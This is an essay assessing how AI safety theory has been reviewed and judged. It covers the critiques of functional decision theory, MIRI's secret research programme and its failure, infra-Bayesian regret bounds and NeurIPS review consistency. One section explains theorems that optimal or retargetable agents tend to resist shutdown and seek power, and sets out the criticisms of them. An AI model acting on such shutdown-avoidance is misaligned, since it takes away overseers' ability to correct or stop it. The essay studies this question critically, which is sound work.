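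Schwarz also describes a case where he thinks FDT followers do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a happy childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life as a parent 40 and never having existed 0. If FDT's output were "no children", there is a 90% chance that he would never have been born. The expected value of that output is therefore 10, compared with 40 for "children", so he has children and is miserable. A CDT follower in his position already exists, so he chooses to have no children and gets 100.

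A commenter under Schwarz's post argued that most of these cases are impossible, since a blackmailer who never errs would never threaten an FDT follower. Schwarz replied that he had meant fallible predictors throughout. Another defender argued that the person holding the letter may exist only hypothetically, in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that this person's refusal keeps the real one from being threatened. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself. The defender's argument is somewhat persuasive if the blackmailer simulates her victims in detail, but much less so if she relies on their reputation.

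### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

Readers can assess Schwarz's complaints about precision whatever they think about blackmail. He found that the paper switched between two definitions. In some passages, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what would happen if you took one box, and in others, what would happen if FDT's output were "one box". These suppositions differ in the blackmail case. If FDT's output were "refuse", there would probably be no threat to refuse, whereas supposing that you refuse means supposing that there is a threat. Schwarz advised them to use only the definition about FDT's output.

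That definition also has a problem, because it can require supposing something mathematically impossible. If the function in fact outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "both boxes" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, but they accept that anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT's output were "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. An FDT follower needs some other way of supposing falsehoods, and Schwarz knew of no good model for one.

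FDT's formula assumes that someone supplies the diagram of what depends on what. Yudkowsky and Soares had already called the lack of a method for constructing this diagram the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They consider the problem technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. This makes it plausible that a method exists, but a referee still cannot apply the theory to a new case without having that method.

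Schwarz also checked a technical claim. The philosopher James Joyce proved a representation theorem that derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on preferences and beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theorem covers FDT too. Schwarz replied that FDT seems to break the theorem's first two conditions, because supposing a mathematical falsehood arguably makes a person's probabilities incoherent, and supposing that FDT's output is "refuse" can make an actual refusal unlikely. Any specialist with Joyce's book could check this objection.

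Another imprecise claim matters more, because the case for FDT depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT followers do at least as well as their rivals in every "fair" problem, meaning roughly one whose outcome depends only on what the person would do in it. They admit they cannot define fairness formally. Schwarz points out that a defender of CDT would call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

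The preprint also contains arithmetic slips that are not among Schwarz's published complaints. It gives an EDT follower's expected winnings from taking one box as $999,000, although its figures imply $990,000. It also has an FDT follower pay if the blackmailer's error rate is 0.011%. At that rate, refusing would cost only $110 on average, so the rate should presumably be 0.11%.

### Earlier theories the paper left out

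Schwarz wrote that FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and a proposal in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, and that the paper mentioned neither. The public preprint does cite several philosophers who had explored similar ideas, including Gauthier, for a later article, and it claims to add only one simple rule. That is a reasonable claim to novelty, but the authors still had to explain how their rule differed from the most similar proposals.

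He also called the paper's criticisms of CDT and EDT "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". Yudkowsky and Soares presented familiar cases as failures of one theory or the other, though defenders of each theory deny that these are failures. They discussed only one formulation of CDT in detail and ignored most of the others. These complaints concern novelty and scholarship, which a specialist can judge without knowing or caring why MIRI wants a decision theory.

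### MacAskill's bomb

William MacAskill posted a second set of objections, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), on LessWrong. He is a moral philosopher who describes himself as not much of a decision theorist. The longest replies came from Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agents*, who had commented on a draft.

In MacAskill's main case, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in Left because she expected you to take Right, and you are the last person in the universe. An FDT follower takes Left. Someone who would take Left even after seeing a bomb there almost never finds one, so this policy saves $100 with a one in 10²⁴ chance of death. It is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill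 considers taking Left absurd because you can see the bomb, and he holds that a person who is certain of the outcome of every option should take the best one.

Demski replied that complaining about the bomb is like complaining about a bet at excellent odds after losing it. He would judge a decision by its expected value before anyone saw anything, whereas MacAskill would judge it by what the person knows now. Each standard leads to the verdict its supporter gives, so the bomb example can't settle which standard is right. Another commenter argued that MacAskill's intuition may be right for people who care only about themselves. If the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb, a selfish person can reason that their choice matters only if they are real, in which case they should take Right. The commenter thought this was less of a problem for AI systems, which need not be selfish.

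MacAskill's other objections concern precision:

- **Predictors who know very little.** If Scots tend to take one box and the English both, a predictor might go by nationality alone. She is not computing your function, so an FDT follower would apparently take both boxes, although the appeal of taking one was supposed to motivate the theory. Demski shared some of this concern but doubted that one box is right when the predictor is so crude.
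- **Sudden jumps.** If one gradually turned a simple physical process into a predictor, FDT's verdict would switch at some point because of a tiny change. Demski replied that every theory has such switches, since a tiny change in value can make one option better than another. He is right, but in FDT's case nobody can yet say where the switch should be.
- **What counts as the same function.** Imagine a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly where ours does not. It may be doing different sums, or the same sums in another notation. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about whether a predictor is running your algorithm. Demski called this a big challenge, but argued that anyone who explains consciousness as computation needs such facts too.
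- **What "more utility" means.** MacAskill found several meanings in the paper, including average winnings over repeated trials and winnings in other possible worlds. Demski supplied his own definition and conceded that the paper had "dropped the ball" by not defining fairness in a simple setting.

Demski also offered logical induction as a partial answer to the worry about incoherent probabilities. But he acknowledged that it does not yet provide the suppositions that FDT requires, and he called this a serious difficulty. He thought CDT would eventually face it too.

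### The version that a journal accepted

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented the same theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals. Benjamin Levinstein is an academic philosopher. The two papers overlap enough to make comparing them useful.

In the main case, Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already predicted perfectly whether you will be in Damascus, in Aleppo or on Mount Olympus, and you escape only by being somewhere other than where he predicted. Olympus is hard to climb, but if you die there you get to talk with the gods.

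| Where you go | Death is there | Death is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Damascus or Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | 500 | −1 |

For any fixed location of Death, each city is better than Olympus. If he is on Olympus, going to a city gives 1,000 and climbing Olympus gives 500. If he is in a city, even dying there gives 0, while climbing Olympus gives −1. CDT followers therefore go to a city, where Death always finds them, and get 0. FDT followers climb Olympus and get 500.

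In another case, adapted from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, you can buy a truly random coin for $1. If you flip it to choose between the two cities, Death cannot predict where you will go, and you have a 50% chance of survival. On the versions of CDT that Levinstein and Soares examine, the coin is worth 499 and at least one city is worth 500 or more, so you decline the coin and die. They expected even committed defenders of CDT to buy the coin.

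Their claims were easier to defend than those in the earlier paper. They conceded that Newcomb's problem could not settle the dispute because intuitions about it are divided. An anonymised manuscript of the paper keeps the letter about termites but leaves out the transparent boxes, the blackmailer who threatens $1 million of damage, and the claim about Joyce's theorem. They also allowed in a footnote that another version of CDT might favour buying the coin.

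They also wrote in terms that philosophers already used. They described CDT through "dependency hypotheses", which state what would happen if one performed each available act. They then defined FDT by replacing the acts with outputs of an algorithm, which is the definition Schwarz had wanted the earlier paper to use throughout. They discussed at length how Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius handle choices in which deciding on an act gives one a reason to change one's mind.

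Levinstein and Soares did not close the largest gap in the theory. They admitted that nobody had a full theory of how to suppose logical falsehoods, or of when two algorithms are similar enough to count, and left both for later work. They also accepted a version of MacAskill's objection about crude predictors. In their account, an FDT follower takes both boxes if the predictor goes only by eye colour. A leading journal was therefore willing to publish an incomplete theory when its authors argued carefully from a few cases where its verdicts were clear.

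Levinstein's name should not have influenced the referees, because the manuscript was anonymous. The anonymity was imperfect, since a draft was circulating by 2019, when MacAskill read it. Levinstein's knowledge of what philosophers expect probably mattered more, though outsiders can't separate its effect from that of the narrower claims and clearer writing. Luck may also explain part of the difference, since one acceptance and one rejection are a small sample and journals reject most submissions.

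Acceptance did not mean that philosophers agreed with the theory. Schwarz had already written that most defenders of CDT would deny that it goes wrong in Ahmed's original coin case. Acceptance was also not a judgment about relevance to AI safety, since the manuscript does not mention AI and none of Schwarz's four standards concerns safety. Schwarz and MacAskill both distinguished what a person should do from what kind of agent an engineer should build. On the second question, Schwarz would build a CDT follower who cares about others, and MacAskill expected the answer to be messy and to depend on the agent's surroundings. Someone designing an AI system would care mostly about that question, and a journal can accept or reject a paper on decision theory without answering it.

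### The dispute since then

Some academic philosophers share the approach. In "Success-First Decision Theories", a chapter in a 2018 volume on Newcomb's problem, Preston Greene argues for judging decision theories by how well their followers do, and he mentions FDT favourably. In a 2022 post, Schwarz himself listed Yudkowsky and Soares's preprint in his references alongside Fisher and the other philosophers whose work it resembles.

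The wider disagreement has changed little. In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which presents the dispute as between analytic philosophers and the Rationalists, the online community around LessWrong. The blogger reports that even among philosophers who sympathise with the Rationalists, nearly all think the Rationalists often make philosophical errors, especially about decision theory. Hostility to outsiders is therefore a poor explanation of the philosophers' verdict. But the philosophers learned decision theory from the same cases and two standard theories, so in Goldman's terms their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

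The blogger argues, among other things, that people who accept FDT would do badly under a government that tortured them for it. Schwarz and MacAskill had made similar points, and Yudkowsky and Soares had answered in the original paper that, for any theory, one can invent a problem that punishes its followers.

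## Research that MIRI kept private

Schwarz and MacAskill could criticise functional decision theory because its authors had published it. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called this research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that a result would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected doing so to help safety in some specific way.

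### What became private

MIRI's main private programme began in 2017. Its researchers were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. This can produce a capable system without its developers understanding how it works or what it is aiming at. MIRI wanted an equally broadly useful method whose results people could understand from the start. The work involved much more programming than MIRI's earlier research, a lot of it in the language Haskell. Soares described these aims but withheld the technical details.

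MIRI still published some agent foundations research. Its *November 2018 newsletter* (2018) listed *Embedded Agency* and several new posts on decision theory. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) highlighted two more recent pieces of public work. One was Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to divide up the world. The other was "infra-Bayesianism", a theory by Kosoy and Alex Appel of how to reason when every hypothesis one can consider may be false. Kosoy and Appel also published a paper in the *Journal of Applied Logics* that year. But MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so a donor who read everything it published would still not know how the main programme was going.

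### Soares's reasons

MIRI kept research private partly because a better theory of safe AI might also help people build dangerous AI. Soares used two comparisons to show why this is hard to predict. The first was interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation. If a measurement lies between 3.9 and 4.1, interval arithmetic puts its square root between 1.97 and 2.03, while ordinary arithmetic would take the square root of 4 and give 2. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a similar discovery about AI would be safe to publish. The second was probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. Soares did not know which of the two MIRI's results would resemble, so he thought MIRI should be cautious and possibly delay publication for a very long time.

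He also wanted researchers to think more freely. Some had been avoiding whole lines of thought because they had not yet worked out whether the results would be safe to publish. They reported that their ideas ranged more widely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them explore an idea before deciding whether to release it.

Finally, Soares thought that explaining unfinished work took time and helped few people. He described MIRI's goal as "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He compared the work to the notes of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. The comparison partly weakens his argument, since Maxwell could do this only because he had read Faraday, who published his experiments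 at length.

Soares said openly that he expected keeping research private to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and to reduce the scientific feedback it got. He also expected MIRI to have more trouble raising money, because donors could not easily tell whether the work was worth supporting. He thought MIRI would probably face most of these problems "in full".

### What a quiet year tells a donor

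When a research group normally publishes its results, a year without any is a bad sign. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that such a group publishes something important in 60% of the years when its research goes well and 10% of the years when it goes badly. The chance of a year with no important publication is then 40% if the research is going well and 90% if it is not, so such a year lowers the odds that it is going well by a factor of 2.25. If the group adopts a policy like MIRI's and the chances of publication fall to 5% and 1%, a year with no important publication lowers those odds by only about 4%. The policy therefore protects the group from suspicion whether or not its research is going well.

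Donors could still look at MIRI's earlier results. Soares suggested something like this when he wrote that people who were not excited by logical induction or functional decision theory probably would not be excited by the new work either. But a record of proving theorems is weaker evidence about a project to build new kinds of software. Donors could also look at whom MIRI hired. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that Edward Kmett, a noted Haskell developer, had joined the research staff. His decision to join is some evidence that the project was serious, though it could also reflect agreement with MIRI's goals. The same review called 2018 "a great year" and reported that research had "continued apace", but nobody outside MIRI could check this.

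Some of the withheld work might have been easy to check. In the 2018 announcement, Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns when an agent can trust a successor that it cannot predict in detail. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." A year later a forum commenter was still hoping that MIRI would write it up, and the solution is not among the public work that MIRI highlighted for 2020. A logician could have judged the proof without knowing about MIRI's other private work, so MIRI missed a chance to give outsiders some evidence.

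Donors had found MIRI hard to assess even when it published more. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, a comparison written for donors, describes MIRI's work as so technical and abstract that its quality is hard to judge independently. After the announcement, a reviewer who compared AI safety charities every year called the new policy "very awkward to deal with". The reviewer accepted that some safety research might have to be secret, and that refusing to fund it would push researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money. But a group might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, or because its members enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. The reviewer said donors should not give money to people just because they say they are doing good things, but did not say that assessment was impossible.

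A researcher funded by MIRI replied that donors could judge an organisation by its public output and treat the private part like overhead. That rule makes sense for donors who think the public work alone is worth the whole budget. Another commenter doubted that the policy had changed much, since few outsiders had checked MIRI's work before. The same is true of most work in academia and industry, but the few checks that did happen mattered, because Reviewer A found the gaps in Lemma 7 and one favourable reading of logical induction led to the large 2017 grant.

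### How Open Philanthropy decided in 2019

In February 2019, three months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended another grant to MIRI. The grant totaled $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* explains in a few sentences that the funder saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as it had before, and that a committee's votes determined the amount. It does not mention the nondisclosure policy or assess any new research.

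Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains how the votes worked. The members were Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the applicants. They read the applicants' submissions, met to discuss them, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals. If five members wanted to give MIRI nothing, $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $7 million, the grant would be $2.6 million. Without the last member, it would be $1.5 million.

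Averaging votes lets one enthusiast have some influence without controlling the decision, which suits a funder looking for a few big successes. But an outsider who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether five people were mildly positive or one was delighted and the others doubtful. Open Philanthropy also did not report whether any committee member had seen MIRI's private research. A vote from someone who had seen it would have been valuable evidence, but if nobody had, the committee was judging MIRI on roughly the same information as other well-informed donors.

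Open Philanthropy admitted that it was overseeing and vetting these organisations less than it wanted to. It also thought that individual donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations. MIRI's donors were especially likely to make this mistake, because they could not read the research and had good reason to rely on someone who might have.

Soares's worry about funding did not come true with the few large funders who mattered most, and their support meant MIRI did not have to convince anyone else. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $7,703,750 through the same committee, with nearly the same explanation. According to *MIRI's 2024 End of Year Update* (2024), MIRI did not run a formal fundraiser between 2019 and the end of 2024, partly because of the major support it received in 2020 and 2021.

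### "Largely failed"

In December 2020 MIRI dropped the 2017 programme as its main effort. Soares wrote in MIRI's update that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. They thought it was moving too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

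MIRI's admission of failure is good evidence of its honesty. It could have kept reporting progress, since no outsider could have contradicted it. The admission also went against MIRI's interest, because funders learned that several years of their money had produced little of what MIRI had hoped for.

The episode reflects less well on MIRI's judgement of its own research. Two years earlier, Soares had written that "none of us expect this research to die soon". At the end of 2019, MIRI was still reporting "steady progress", although it was disappointed with the concrete results. The charity reviewer gave that report little weight, arguing that organisations' accounts of themselves mostly reflect how optimistic they are. A commenter replied that a somewhat negative report was more believable than a cheerful one, and events the next year supported the commenter's view. But the warning came late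 for anyone who had donated because of the earlier optimism.

Soares did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. The difference matters to a funder. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, another group should perhaps try it again. If the problem was too hard, a second attempt would probably fail too. If the theory was wrong, the mathematical intuition that MIRI used to choose its problems is less trustworthy than its supporters believed. Outsiders cannot tell from the 2020 update which explanation is right, because it does not describe what MIRI built, what it tried, or where it got stuck. MIRI had a reason to withhold these details, since many of its researchers still had some hope for the theory, but other researchers may now unknowingly repeat its mistakes.

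It is also unclear whether secrecy contributed to the failure. Soares had expected the policy to speed up research considerably. But after years at MIRI, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he thought secret research was much slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets. He had also found it hard to see how secret work would affect the world. The idea at MIRI had always been that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but he never knew what. Demski was asking the public for donations at the time, which gave him some reason to favour openness, though he still thought that work on dangerous AI capabilities should be private. Both relied on impressions rather than measurements, but Soares's came from how researchers felt at retreats, while Demski's came from several years of work during the period in question.

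### The end of MIRI's agent foundations team

Agent foundations research at MIRI outlasted the 2017 programme by several years. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, the organisation's new chief executive, reported that MIRI had supported both on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. He announced that policy and public communication would now probably take priority over research. In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered refocusing the team, or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

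MIRI's announcement praised some of the team's work as "stellar", and its leaders did not conclude that the theorems were wrong or uninteresting. They questioned the work's relevance, much as the 2016 advisers had doubted that HRAD could help if deep learning succeeded soon. But the advisers preferred other alignment research, while MIRI's leaders doubted that any alignment research would succeed quickly enough and wanted governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI.

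Garrabrant, Demski and their former colleague Sam Eisenstat have since joined a new agent foundations team at Resolution, an organisation that works on automating alignment research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen wrote that this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, which he thinks is also true of most AI safety work. The researchers who still do this work therefore share much of the sceptics' view about timing, but they think it is worth continuing in case there is more time.

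### Confidential review

In 2018, the charity reviewer suggested a compromise in which major donors would read the secret research and tell smaller donors whether it was worth supporting. The reviewer added that if MIRI was already doing this, it had not said so publicly. Open Philanthropy had done something similar on a small scale in 2016, when it commissioned reviews of Kosoy's unfinished draft and kept the reviews private.

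A better version would use named outsiders who are not donors. Each year, two or three of them could read the research under a confidentiality agreement and publish short answers to questions agreed in advance, such as whether the software does what the researchers claim, whether the tiling proof is correct, and whether the group met the goals it set the year before. Readers could then look up the reviewers' qualifications and their ties to the group, which they could not do for the anonymous person who praised logical induction. In MIRI's case, a reviewer might also have been able to say in 2020 which of Soares's three explanations was most likely.

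Such a review would have left researchers most of the freedom Soares wanted. They could still have thought privately for months and kept their most dangerous ideas out of the review. Soares had also left open the possibility of sharing some findings with other closed safety groups. His worry about speeding up AI is a good reason not to publish the details of a new training method, but a weak reason not to let a trusted logician check a proof.

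Finding reviewers who could judge relevance would have been harder. Christiano was an obvious candidate, but he worked at OpenAI, one of the companies that might have used a new insight to build more powerful AI. A specialist in programming languages would have been less of a risk and could have checked the Haskell code, but would have known little about whether it could replace gradient descent. Readers would also have had to trust the reviewers' conclusions without seeing detailed reasons like those in Reviewer A's published report.

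## Safety theorems before machine learning conference reviewers

Nobody outside MIRI could referee the research it kept private. Other safety theorists published their ideas as theorems about reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Machine learning researchers routinely judge such theorems, mostly for conferences, which matter more in their field than journals do.

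### Counting the goals that favour shutdown

Some researchers have argued since 2008 that a capable AI system would resist shutdown and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Sceptics reply that this attributes human instincts to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to replace the argument with a proof. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published the paper.

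The setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the chances of moving from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number of points, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most points.

Suppose a robot can either stop, which shuts it down permanently, or continue to a junction, from which it can go to a workshop, a library or a garden and stay there forever. If the robot maximises its average reward over unlimited time, only the end state matters. The four end states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in some order. Shutdown is worth 4 points in six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, or 75%, the optimal policy is to continue.

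This is essentially what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions. They take any reward function, list every way of reassigning its values to different states, and count the versions in which each action is better. If one end state is worth a point and the others nothing, continuing is better in three versions and stopping in one. If three are worth a point and the fourth nothing, continuing is better in one version and stopping in none, because the two actions are equally good in the other three. Their theorem guarantees that, in an environment like this one, stopping is never better in more versions than continuing is, whatever reward function one starts with. It does not give the size of the majority, so the 75% comes from counting.

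They define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best result an agent can get from there. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state offers 0.5 on average. The junction offers 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers. Continuing is therefore the power-seeking action. A robot that cared only about the next state would have no tendency to choose it, since the junction and the shutdown state are equally likely to have the higher reward.

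The vote counts possible reward functions, whether or not engineers would choose them. An engineer who wants the robot to stop can give shutdown the 4 points. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but suspect that ones that do not reward harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. They also acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments, although they expect the main conclusions to generalise.

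### Pac-Man with random ghosts

Some of the most detailed public criticism of the theorem came from a forum reader who reported spending more than 40 hours on the paper, including earlier versions. The reader counted about 19 non-trivial definitions and could not find a simple description of the environments the main claim applied to. Turner disagreed with nearly everything in the reader's first comment, but later agreed that the paper did not state the general condition and needed to explain it better.

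The reader also challenged an example in which Turner and colleagues apply their result to the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player. They conclude that for most reward functions the optimal player avoids dying immediately, because a living player can still reach many other end states. The result they cite requires that the player can reach particular end states with certainty. If a ghost moves at random, the player cannot guarantee any particular final position of the board, so the result does not apply.

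This objection is more than a technicality in the robot example. Suppose the robot reaches the room it chose 80% of the time and each of the other two rooms 10% of the time. Three of the four end states are worth 1 point and the fourth is worth nothing, which gives four versions of the rewards. Continuing is better if shutdown is the worthless state. In the other three versions, shutdown is better because it guarantees 1 point, while continuing is worth at most 0.9 on average because the robot may end up in the worthless room. If the rewards are instead random numbers between 0 and 1, continuing is still better 67.5% of the time. The intuition behind the theorem therefore still holds on average, but the guarantee for every reward function is lost.

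Turner and colleagues mention that irregular randomness can make their conditions hard to meet. The theorem is correct, but a reader who trusted the abstract would probably overestimate how much it covers.

The claims also became narrower over time. According to the same reader, the authors concluded from a theorem in the paper's second version that far-sighted optimal agents usually acquire resources. By June 2021 this conclusion was only a conjecture, as it is in the published version. The reader still worried that the title would make people think the authors had proved a central argument about the danger of AI.

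### Turner's verdict on his own theorem

In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the LessWrong post in which he had explained this research. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does.

The theorem treats reward as the agent's goal. In training, however, reward is usually a signal for adjusting the numbers in a neural network, and the resulting system need not aim at reward. Suppose engineers give the robot 1 point for reaching the workshop and 10 for reaching the garden, but during training it only finds the workshop. A robot following the optimal policy would go to the garden, but the trained robot will probably keep going to the workshop. Counting optimal policies therefore does not show what trained robots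 tend to do. Turner had already made the same criticism of the paper and added disclaimers to it before he wrote the note, though he remained proud of the work.

He had also begun to replace the assumption he disliked. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, covers many ways of making decisions, from optimal to random, including some that involve learning. It requires the decision-maker to be "retargetable", meaning roughly that someone can redirect it towards different outcomes by changing its reward function or another parameter. If far more settings lead to survival than to shutdown, most settings produce a system that survives. NeurIPS accepted this paper too, and Turner thought it had a real chance of applying to realistic systems. But the result is still based on counting possible settings, and engineers do not choose settings at random.

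In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad also examines how much several of these theorems, including both of Turner's, bear on the likelihood that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. The title suggests that he sees limits to what they show.

Turner's note is good evidence about relevance because it criticized his own well-known theorem, which he had an interest in defending. He had some reason to play the theorem down, since he had become more excited about another theory of how trained systems acquire goals, but his argument does not depend on that theory. NeurIPS referees could have raised the same objection in 2021, but they were reviewing a theorem about optimal policies, and the paper stated openly that the theorem was not yet about trained ones.

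### A bet valued by its worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, the theory that Kosoy and Appel began publishing in 2020, starts from a different weakness in standard models. One of the advisers had pointed out in 2016 that a learner can go wrong if none of its hypotheses about the world is true. Kosoy's draft, "Optimal Predictors", had received very mixed reviews that year.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates the basic idea with two urns. Suppose a bet pays $100 if you draw a red ball. Half the balls in the first urn are red, so a bet on that urn is worth $50. The second urn contains only red and black balls, in unknown proportions. An ordinary Bayesian has no reason to favour either colour and so also values a bet on the second urn at $50, but many people prefer to bet on the first.

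Suppose you know that between 30% and 70% of the balls in the second urn are red. Under the alternative rule, you value a bet by the worst probability in that range. A bet on red is then worth $30, and so is a bet on black, because at worst only 30% of the balls are black. Both bets together are still worth the full $100, because one of them must win.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the idea to an agent that chooses repeatedly. A hypothesis gives each action a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The true distribution may change within that set from one choice to the next, even in response to the agent's earlier actions. The paper's first example is a household robot. It can predict fairly well how objects move, but it can only narrow down what people will do, and people may change their behaviour because of the robot.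 The robot's hypothesis can describe the objects in detail while giving only a range of possibilities for the people.

The measure of success is regret, which here means how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best guarantee that a true hypothesis offers. Suppose that each day the agent can either take a sure half point or make a bet that pays 1 point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The best guarantee is half a point a day, or 5,000 points over 10,000 days. If the agent's expected total is 4,900 points in the worst case, its regret is 100. If regret grows with the square root of time, it reaches 1,000 after a million days, but the average daily shortfall drops from 0.01 to 0.001 points.

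Learning theorists more often compare an agent with the best choice in hindsight. If the bet had paid out 70% of the time, that standard would be 7,000 points rather than 5,000. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) acknowledges that competing with a worst-case guarantee is easier. Appel and Kosoy have a good reason for choosing the easier standard, because in some environments of this kind every learner's hindsight regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Their agent also need not stay pessimistic. If the bet always pays at least 60% of the time and one of the agent's hypotheses includes this minimum, the agent must earn about 0.6 points a day to keep its regret low.

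### What regret bounds gained and lost

Recasting the theory this way made its novelty and significance much easier to judge. A referee for a learning theory conference can compare the new bounds with older ones without sharing Kosoy's views about AI. For problems with T episodes of H steps each, S states and A actions, regret under Appel and Kosoy's method grows no faster than H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was H²∛(SAT²). The new bound is better when T is large, because √T grows more slowly than T^(2/3).

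Anyone who can do the algebra can also work out when the new bound improves on the old one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it does so once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. That is 20 episodes with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, and a billion episodes with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps. The academics who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* had no comparable calculation, and they had to ask why anyone should want its conditions.

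Appel and Kosoy also say plainly that their upper and lower bounds do not match and that they have no efficient algorithm for the problem above. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret that grows with the square root of T. *Inductive Coherence* had a similar gap between what a program can do in principle and what it can do in a reasonable time, but learning theorists are used to treating the statistical and computational parts of a problem separately.

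The translation left out part of the original theory. The regret bounds use plain sets of probability distributions, which statisticians and philosophers already used. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that the basic objects of infra-Bayesianism also carry an offset, a number added to the expected value. A referee who approves the regret bounds has not assessed the reasons for the offset. The paper's experiments help readers who cannot follow the proofs, but one would expect agents that plan for the worst case to do well when tested on it.

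The safety motivation also became less prominent. Appel and Kosoy introduce their results with a household robot, a self-driving car and an automated investor, examples that would interest someone who had never heard of AI alignment. A specialist can therefore recommend the paper without considering its relevance to safety, which probably makes a fair review more likely.

### Two committees for the same papers

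NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split the reviewers at random into two groups and sent about 10% of the submissions to both. The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated it on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). This time, reviewers did not know that a second committee had the same paper.

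| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

About half of the accepted papers would have been different if other people had reviewed them. The committees disagreed on only about a quarter of all papers because most submissions were ones that both easily agreed to reject. If they had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of papers in 2014 and 35.1% in 2021, so the reviewers did better than chance, though not by a large margin. Some of the disagreement concerned borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted the closest calls as agreement, the disagreement rate for 2021 fell from 23% to 16%.

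The committees agreed least about which papers deserved special attention. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or "spotlight" and the other picked 25, but both chose only three of the same papers. A funder looking for exceptional work, as Open Philanthropy was when it gave MIRI its larger grant, should not rely much on these selections.

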